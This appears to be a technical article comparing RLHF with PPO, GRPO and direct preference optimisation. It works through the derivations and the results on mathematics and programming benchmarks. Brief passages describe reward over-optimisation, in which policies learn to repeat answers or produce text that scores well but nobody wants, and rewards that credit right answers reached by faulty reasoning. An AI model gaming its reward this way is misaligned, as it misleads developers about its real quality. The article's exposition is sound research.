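# Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback on complex reasoning tasks

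## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the role of the critic

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers first fit a separate model that scores answers roughly as the judges would, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the same judgements, without a scoring model. DPO is simpler and takes less computation, but published comparisons have often found that it does worse than RLHF on mathematics and programming, and researchers disagree about why.

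Part of the difficulty is that DPO leaves out several parts of RLHF at once. It has no scoring model and no second model called the critic, and in its basic form it generates no new answers during training. Judging which omission matters requires knowing what each part does.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens in turn. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which makes it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions.

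A pretrained model may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each answer. The loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, also called the policy, gives to $y$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimising this loss amounts to imitating whoever wrote the demonstrations. The training data include no examples of answers to avoid.

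A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. People may have made the choice, but Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that rankings also come from other language models and from votes on web posts.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, set the classic pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method, which used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for collecting comparisons and 31,000, without human answers or labels, for reinforcement learning. For each comparison prompt, labellers ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Preference data are noisy, and these labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions.

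### The reward model

To turn pairs into scores, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

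Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

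The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next token. Developers train it with the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Once trained, the model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no labeller has seen.

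### The objective and the PPO update

The reinforcement learning stage looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The inner average is over answers $y$ generated by the policy $\pi$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

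The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences, and a policy optimised too hard against it can produce text that scores well but that nobody wants. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Efficient RLHF* on StackExchange questions, where several of their policies learned to repeat their answers. InstructGPT applies the penalty at every token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the log ratio is about 0.69, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward for that token by about 0.07.

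Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that RLHF has classically used to pursue this objective. It works in a loop. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm works out for each token an advantage, written $A_t$, which measures how much better things went than expected. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. For each token it maximises

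$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The clip function holds this ratio within $\varepsilon$ of 1. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. Once updates have lifted that probability past 0.12, the gradient for the token drops to zero and the push stops. A token with a negative advantage gets the same treatment below 0.08. Lambert reports that developers commonly take between one and four such steps on a batch before generating a new one, so the answers in use are never far out of date.

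### What the critic predicts

PPO measures whether an answer did better than expected by comparing its reward with a prediction from the critic, or value model. The critic is a second trained network that takes in the prompt and the part of the answer written so far and predicts the reward the finished answer will get. It makes a new prediction after every token. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the reward the answer actually gets minus the critic's prediction at that point.

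Lambert illustrates this with an answer that receives a reward of 0.73. The critic's predictions rise from 0.45 through 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 to 0.73 as the model generates the answer. Subtracting each prediction from 0.73 gives advantages of 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. Training reinforces the early tokens most, because that is where the reward most exceeded the critic's prediction.

Most implementations use a refinement called generalised advantage estimation, which also uses the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 for the first three lines of an algebra solution, then 0.2 when the policy omits a minus sign in the fourth. The fall of 0.5 counts against the tokens that contain the error, even though no reward arrives until the end of the answer. Working out which steps caused a success or failure is called credit assignment,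 and it is the main reason to expect a critic to help with long chains of reasoning.

The critic's predictions serve as a baseline, which reduces the noise in each update. Subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prompt and the text so far leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero and the baseline's contribution averages to zero. With unlimited samples, PPO could therefore work without a baseline. In practice, samples are few and the reward, often just 0 or 1, varies a great deal, so reducing the noise helps. Generalised advantage estimation also uses the critic's predictions to estimate later rewards, so a poor critic can bias the updates.

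Accurate critics are hard to train. The reward model usually scores only the last token, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, identifies as an obstacle to training a critic that is accurate at every earlier token. The critic also needs continual updating, because its predictions concern the current policy and the policy keeps changing. The InstructGPT developers used reward models of 6 billion parameters, even for a policy of 175 billion, partly because training larger ones could be unstable and they needed to initialise the critic from the reward model.

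The critic is also expensive. PPO usually keeps four models in memory:

| Model | Starts as | Job in a training step | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The supervised fine-tuned model | Generates the answers | Yes |
| Reference model | A copy of the same model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | A model fitted to preference pairs | Scores each finished answer | No |
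| Critic | Usually a copy of the reward model | Predicts the final reward from each partial answer | Yes |

The policy and the critic need the most memory because they are trained, so each also needs room for its gradients and the optimiser's running statistics. Santacroce and colleagues put PPO's memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning. They estimated 220 gigabytes for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters handling one answer at a time, while the graphics processors they used held 80 each. PPO also takes time. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts six model runs in a single PPO step. The policy generates the answers, the other three models process them, and then the policy and the critic are each updated. Generation is slow because it proceeds one token at a time.

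The four roles do not require four full networks. Santacroce and colleagues used one shared base network with small sets of add-on weights for the policy and the critic. With separate add-ons, their 7-billion-parameter model won an average of 55.5% of comparisons against the other methods they tested, as judged by GPT-4. When the policy and the critic shared a single set of add-ons, the figure fell to 46.5%, below the 48.6% for plain supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that sharing the add-ons worsened PPO's known instability. None of their four datasets centred on mathematics, so the result is more relevant to the engineering of critics than to reasoning.

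### GRPO and the group average

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the critic but keeps the rest of the training loop. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward replaces the critic's estimate of the expected reward.

If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.25. GRPO in its original form then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, 0.43, giving 1.73 and −0.58. The clipped PPO update then works much as before.

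Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving more weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If only one answer in 64 is correct, for example, its advantage is 0.98 before scaling and about 7.9 after, because the standard deviation is so small. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. Lambert sees a drawback in omitting it, since a rare success on a hard problem may be just what the policy should learn from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that when every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

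Researchers used sample averages as baselines before GRPO. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others, which in the example gives 1 for the correct answer and −0.33 for each wrong one. These values are four thirds of the unscaled GRPO figures. Zeng and colleagues relay an argument from the RLOO literature that updates in language model fine-tuning are not noisy enough to justify PPO's caution.

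GRPO loses detail within an answer because every token gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a false start, training reinforces that too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which another model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. This restores some of the detail but requires an extra model.

GRPO also needs more answers per prompt than PPO, which can learn from one. The DeepSeek researchers generated 64 for each of about 144,000 questions. Their trained model beat the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model they started from on every benchmark they ran, including ones unrelated to the training questions. So reinforcement learning can improve mathematical reasoning without a critic. This does not show that PPO's critic is useless, and testing whether the lack of a critic explains DPO's weaker results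 would take separate experiments. But GRPO removes much less of PPO than DPO does, because it still generates new answers throughout training and scores each one.

### Reasoning benchmarks and verifiable rewards

In the studies that compare these methods, "complex reasoning" nearly always means one of two things: mathematics problems that take several steps, or competitive programming, in which a program must pass a set of tests. A few benchmarks recur:

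- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, most of which take between two and eight steps of arithmetic.
- MATH holds 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Many studies report results on Math500, a sample of 500 of them.
- APPS holds 10,000 programming problems at three levels, from introductory exercises to competition questions.
- CodeContests is a collection of competitive programming problems that DeepMind assembled for its AlphaCode system.
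- pass@k is a measure, used mostly for code, of the chance that at least one of k generated answers is correct. A policy that solves a problem in one attempt out of four has a pass@1 of 25% on it.

GSM8K and MATH are old tests by the standards of the field. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO had already reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH in early 2024. A gain of a few points on either test is evidence of how a training method affects a small model, but it is little evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

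Mathematics and code also differ from conversation in that a program can check the answer, which affects the comparisons. A verifiable reward comes from such a check and is typically 1 if the final answer matches a known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. It needs no labellers or learned reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues used both kinds of reward on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a reward model for everyday requests and a checking tool for mathematics that treats 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer.

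Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs from their training problems because matching a final answer cannot verify a proof, and multiple-choice questions because a policy can guess the answers without useful reasoning. Even on the problems that remain, a policy that reaches the right number by faulty steps earns the full reward. *DeepSeekMath* is a mixed case. Its reward came from a learned model, but that model was trained on judgements of correctness rather than on preferences.

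The same check can produce preference pairs, with a correct answer as the chosen one and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. Studies of reasoning usually apply DPO this way, so many comparisons labelled "DPO versus RLHF" contain no human feedback. If PPO gets its reward from test results and DPO gets pairs of passing and failing programs, neither method uses a learned reward model, so a difference in their results cannot come from one. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the critic or of fresh answers, but it does not show how the two methods compare when people's noisy judgements are the only signal.

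## How direct preference optimisation removes the reward model and the critic

PPO and GRPO search for a good policy by generating answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy. DPO instead uses the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which can be written down without any training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used that solution to turn the reward model's loss into a loss on the language model.

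### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

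Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm. The expression is then the average log ratio between $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. It would be a KL divergence if the second quantity were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one over all answers. Dividing by their sum corrects this. The sum is called the partition function:

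$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so training cannot change it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

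Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of correct answers by $\exp(1/0.5)$, or 7.39, which gives 1.48. The 0.8 probability of wrong answers is unchanged. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the two, 2.28, and dividing 1.48 by it shows that the best policy is right 65% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

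Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could not use it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ 100-token answers.

### From the best policy to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by turning the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

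In the example, the first term is 0.59 for a correct answer and −0.41 for a wrong one. The second term is 0.41 for both, and adding it gives back the original rewards of 1 and 0.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers. When both answers respond to the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. What remains is a formula for the chance that a judge prefers one answer, written entirely in terms of the best policy and the reference model. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the preference pairs with the loss

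$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss, but with a separate network's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the chosen answer becomes about seven times as likely as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, the margin between them is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or 0.474. The loss depends only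 on this margin, so it would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 6.

A larger $\beta$ lets the policy fit the same preferences while moving less from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.5$, the changes in the example would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

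Rafailov et al. proved that forcing the reward into the form of a log ratio does not rule out any preferences that a reward function could represent. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function puts it in this form. The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, so the predicted preferences and the best policy stay the same.

### The gradient and its weighting term

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

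$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the error in the implicit ranking, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 once the margin reaches 0.5, as in the worked example. It is 0.88 for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a margin of 2, and 0.12 for a pair that it ranks correctly by the same margin.

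Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight in DPO's gradient. Its summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can push down a rejected answer's log-probability indefinitely unless something weakens the push. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the weight, because the reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight and unlikelihood training therefore removes both.

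### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also optimises over every possible distribution of answers, which assumes that the policy can represent the optimum, but a real network has limited capacity and may not. The reference model must also give every answer a probability above zero, which language models do by construction. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies if the data are unlimited and the models can represent the true reward and the best policy. If a model can't represent its target, the two methods can produce policies of different quality.

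Pairs that come from a correctness check fit the Bradley-Terry model badly. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, the model predicts that the correct answer will win 73% of comparisons, but in these datasets it wins all of them. The loss keeps falling as the reward margin grows, so no finite margin is best. How far the policy ends up from the reference model then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

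### Why DPO needs no critic

DPO does not need a critic to predict, partway through an answer, how it will turn out. Both answers in a pair are already complete and ranked, and one pass through the model gives the probability of every token in each. DPO computes the loss and its exact gradient from those probabilities.

DPO also does not need the critic as a baseline, because the baseline cancels along with the partition function. Rafailov and colleagues interpret $\beta \log Z(x)$ as a value function for the prompt. In the example it was 0.41, the highest value the RLHF objective can reach on that problem. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that this term cancels only when the data consist of paired answers. When the data consist of single answers, each with its own rating, the term stays in the loss and the developer has to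 train a model to estimate it.

One drawback of doing without a critic is that DPO applies the same weight to every token in an answer, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes. If a rejected algebra solution goes wrong in its fourth line, the update also pushes down the probability of the three correct lines before it. If both answers open with exactly the same words, however, the upward and downward pushes on that opening cancel exactly. GRPO in its usual form also weights all the tokens in an answer equally, so this drawback distinguishes DPO from PPO but not from reinforcement learning in general.

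### The policy as its own value function

The original derivation treats a whole answer as a single action, although a language model chooses one token at a time. Two of the researchers behind DPO later reworked it at the level of tokens, with others, and concluded that a trained policy contains something like a critic. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write $s_t$ for the prompt plus the text so far and $a_t$ for the next token. $V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward, less the KL penalty, that the best policy can expect from that point on. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the corresponding total if the next token is $a_t$. The best policy then satisfies

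$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities by the same kind of exponential formula. Its logits can therefore play the part of $Q^*$, and any language model is the best policy for some token-level reward. Combining the formula with the relation between $Q^*$ and the reward gives

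$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Adding up these terms over an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels in the comparison just as $Z(x)$ did, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

If the reward arrives only at the end, the left-hand side for every earlier token equals the change in value that the token causes. PPO gets this kind of signal from its critic, but the critic estimates values for the current policy rather than the best one. In the earlier example of a missing minus sign, the critic's prediction fell from 0.7 to 0.2. If $V^*$ fell by the same amount at a single token, the best policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would be about 150 times less likely than the reference model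 to produce that token.

That result describes the best policy, but training constrains only log-probability totals over whole answers. In the worked example, the rejected answer's log-probability fell by 3, and the loss would be the same whether one faulty token lost all 3 or thirty tokens lost 0.1 each. DPO can locate the fault only if the data happen to reveal it, for instance because the same mistake appears in many rejected answers and few chosen ones. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues accept that the training data determine how close the learned values come to the true ones.

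Their direct evidence is a set of illustrations. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors in it, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The token-level implicit rewards changed at both errors and hardly at all elsewhere. They also tried beam search, which keeps several probable partial answers in play while the model writes. With five beams, the model's win rate against the preferred human summaries rose by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4, but larger numbers of beams produced longer and worse summaries. The gain is consistent with the theory, but beam search would also help any model whose more probable answers tend to be better.

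*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that plain DPO gave imprecise token-level rewards on a pair of general-purpose answers, while a modified version put more weight on the words that mattered. This is also an illustration, which the paper uses to argue for the modified method.

Mathematics provides better evidence. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained models whose log ratios predicted whether whole solutions were correct, then used the same log ratios to score individual steps. On MATH, these scores beat those of the other step-scoring methods in the comparison, and adding step labels brought no further improvement. So training on outcomes alone can yield useful information about steps. But the models only judged solutions, so the result does not show that a policy trained this way makes fewer reasoning mistakes. A survey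 of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), infers that any preference-trained model already encodes credit assignment, but the theorem guarantees only that the model encodes values for some reward, which may be a poor match for the real one.

### What DPO drops

As developers usually apply it, DPO leaves out four things that PPO uses. Only two of the omissions follow from the derivation.

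| Part left out | Does the derivation force this? | Can a developer restore it with the same loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | Yes, inside the loss | Only outside the loss, to label new pairs |
| Critic | Yes | No, the loss has no term for it |
| Sampling during training | No | Yes, by generating new answers and ranking them |
| Prompts without labelled answers | No | Yes, by generating and ranking answers to them |

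The derivation does not specify which model writes the pairs of answers. Given unlimited pairs covering all possible answers, and a policy able to represent the optimum, the loss would have the same minimum whichever model wrote them. Rafailov and colleagues begin their outline of the method by sampling two answers per prompt from the reference model, but they recommend existing public datasets for convenience. If the model that wrote a dataset's answers is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred answers, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

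Other researchers have kept the DPO loss but restored sampling during training. Shi and colleagues define an online form of DPO in which the answers may come from the current policy. *D2PO* (2024) tested the DPO loss on newly sampled answers ranked by a fixed reward model, and Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, examined an iterative version that also uses a learned reward model. So if offline DPO does worse than PPO on a reasoning task, the missing critic is only one possible cause.

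Giving up sampling also changes how the KL penalty works. PPO measures the penalty on answers the policy has just generated, so it can counteract drift in whatever answers the policy produces. Offline DPO measures log ratios only on the answers in its dataset. Xu and colleagues consider the penalty on newly generated answers an extra safeguard for PPO.

Because offline DPO does not sample new responses, it cannot use a prompt without a ranked pair. PPO needs only prompts once a reward model exists, and developers can choose them separately from the preference data. Ivison and colleagues treat this choice as a separate ingredient of PPO and test whether prompts closer to the target task improve the results. In the Reddit experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, PPO had additional unlabelled prompts and DPO did not. The extra prompts gave PPO no visible advantage when both models were tested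 on news articles, where DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. But summarising news is a weak guide to mathematics, where each new problem with a known answer gives the policy another chance to find a solution that no dataset contains.

### Savings in memory and engineering

DPO needs two models where PPO usually needs four, and it trains only one of them. The other, the reference model, is frozen and the answers are fixed, so a developer can compute all the reference probabilities once, store them and unload the model before training. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, estimates that this cuts peak memory by about 50%. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes doing this for an open model with 70 billion parameters, while also processing the chosen and rejected answers in separate passes. It reports that the two changes cut memory use and left the training loss almost identical.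 Storing the probabilities in advance works only with a fixed dataset, so part of DPO's memory saving comes from the fact that it is usually trained offline, and not from its loss.

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) compared PPO with a variant that uses a frozen value model and no reward model. Memory use per graphics processor fell from 41.4 to 27.5 gigabytes, even though the variant still generated answers during training.

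DPO saves time mainly by not generating answers during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) analyses the steps that each algorithm must perform in sequence. GRPO, like PPO, has to wait while the policy writes each answer. DPO processes all the tokens of a finished answer at once, so its computation resembles that of supervised fine-tuning. The training times measured in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) are consistent with this analysis. Three passes over the training data took about 33 hours for DPO on one Nvidia H100 processor and about 80 hours for GRPO on two to four of them, or roughly five to ten times as much processor time. Supervised fine-tuning took 11 hours on one processor.

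Larger projects show a similar difference. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another family of open models, says a full set of DPO runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 processors per run. The final reinforcement learning runs for its 32-billion-parameter model took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems. An unstable computing cluster also delayed the DPO work. Training times like these exclude the time needed to generate and rank DPO's pairs, which developers must do beforehand unless they reuse an existing dataset.

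DPO is also simpler to implement. A basic version of the loss takes four lines of code, and the rest of the program is close to ordinary fine-tuning. When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, recalls that it took some months to find settings that worked for DPO, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-Beta showed that October that the method could work well, and Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or a variant of it.

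The experiments in the paper that introduced DPO gave these developers good reason to expect it to perform as well as PPO. Those experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters and covered the sentiment of film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, but not mathematics or programming.

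## Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO on the same tasks

The original DPO experiments did not include mathematics or programming, where one wrong step usually makes the whole answer wrong. Two studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO on such problems. Xu and colleagues trained models to write competition programs and used test results as feedback. Ivison and colleagues trained a general chat model on ordinary preference data, then measured it on 11 benchmarks that included mathematics and code. PPO did better in both studies, but its lead was far larger in the programming study.

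### Competitive programming with Code Llama

Xu and colleagues used Code Llama, a family of programming models from Meta, at three sizes. For PPO, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. APPS has no preference pairs, so they used an iterative form of DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and the researchers used the tests to sort these into chosen and rejected answers. On many problems all five programs failed, so they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer.

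The table gives pass@5 on APPS as a percentage.

| Model size | Problem level | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | Interview | 7.8 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 7 billion | Competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13 billion | Introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 13 billion | Interview | 8.7 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| 13 billion | Competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
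| 34 billion | Introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34 billion | Interview | 10.1 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| 34 billion | Competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO scored below supervised fine-tuning at every model size and difficulty level. PPO's results depended on model size. It also fell slightly short of supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters, but it more than doubled the score on competition problems at 34 billion. One plausible reason is that PPO can only reinforce correct programs that the policy writes, and a larger model writes more of them. However, three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend.

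CodeContests is harder, and the researchers used only the 34-billion-parameter model on it. They scored it by 10@1k, in which the model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, the public tests in the problem statement filter them, and ten are run on the hidden tests. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%.

Offline DPO scored 0%. It trained Code Llama on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, none of which the model had written. After one pass through these pairs, the model produced meaningless fragments of code. PPO improved on the starting model's 15.2% by 7.2 points, so most of the 22.4-point gap between PPO and offline DPO comes from DPO reducing the starting score to zero.

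In a further experiment on APPS, Xu and colleagues found that DPO depended heavily on its starting point. Its average pass@5 was 0.24% when training started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter model and 12.8% when it started from the fine-tuned version, whose output was closer to the programs in the preference data. PPO reached 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points. The researchers connect DPO's sensitivity to their theorem that it can favour answers its data do not cover.

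### How hard the researchers tuned each method

PPO's lead on APPS depended on three changes to its training. Without them, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. Iterative DPO solved 34.2%, about 16 percentage points more than PPO without the changes.

Xu and colleagues added the changes one at a time to the 34-billion-parameter model:

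| Training | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS competition, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which keeps update sizes steady. It accounts for 20 of the 26 points that PPO gained on introductory problems. Larger batches, 512 by default, average out more of the noise in each update. A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty ties the policy less tightly to its starting point.

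The changes mattered much less for dialogue. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, basic PPO averaged 0.706 and DPO 0.611 when scored by a separate reward model. All three changes together raised PPO's score only to 0.718. A PPO setup that worked well on dialogue could therefore still fail badly on code.

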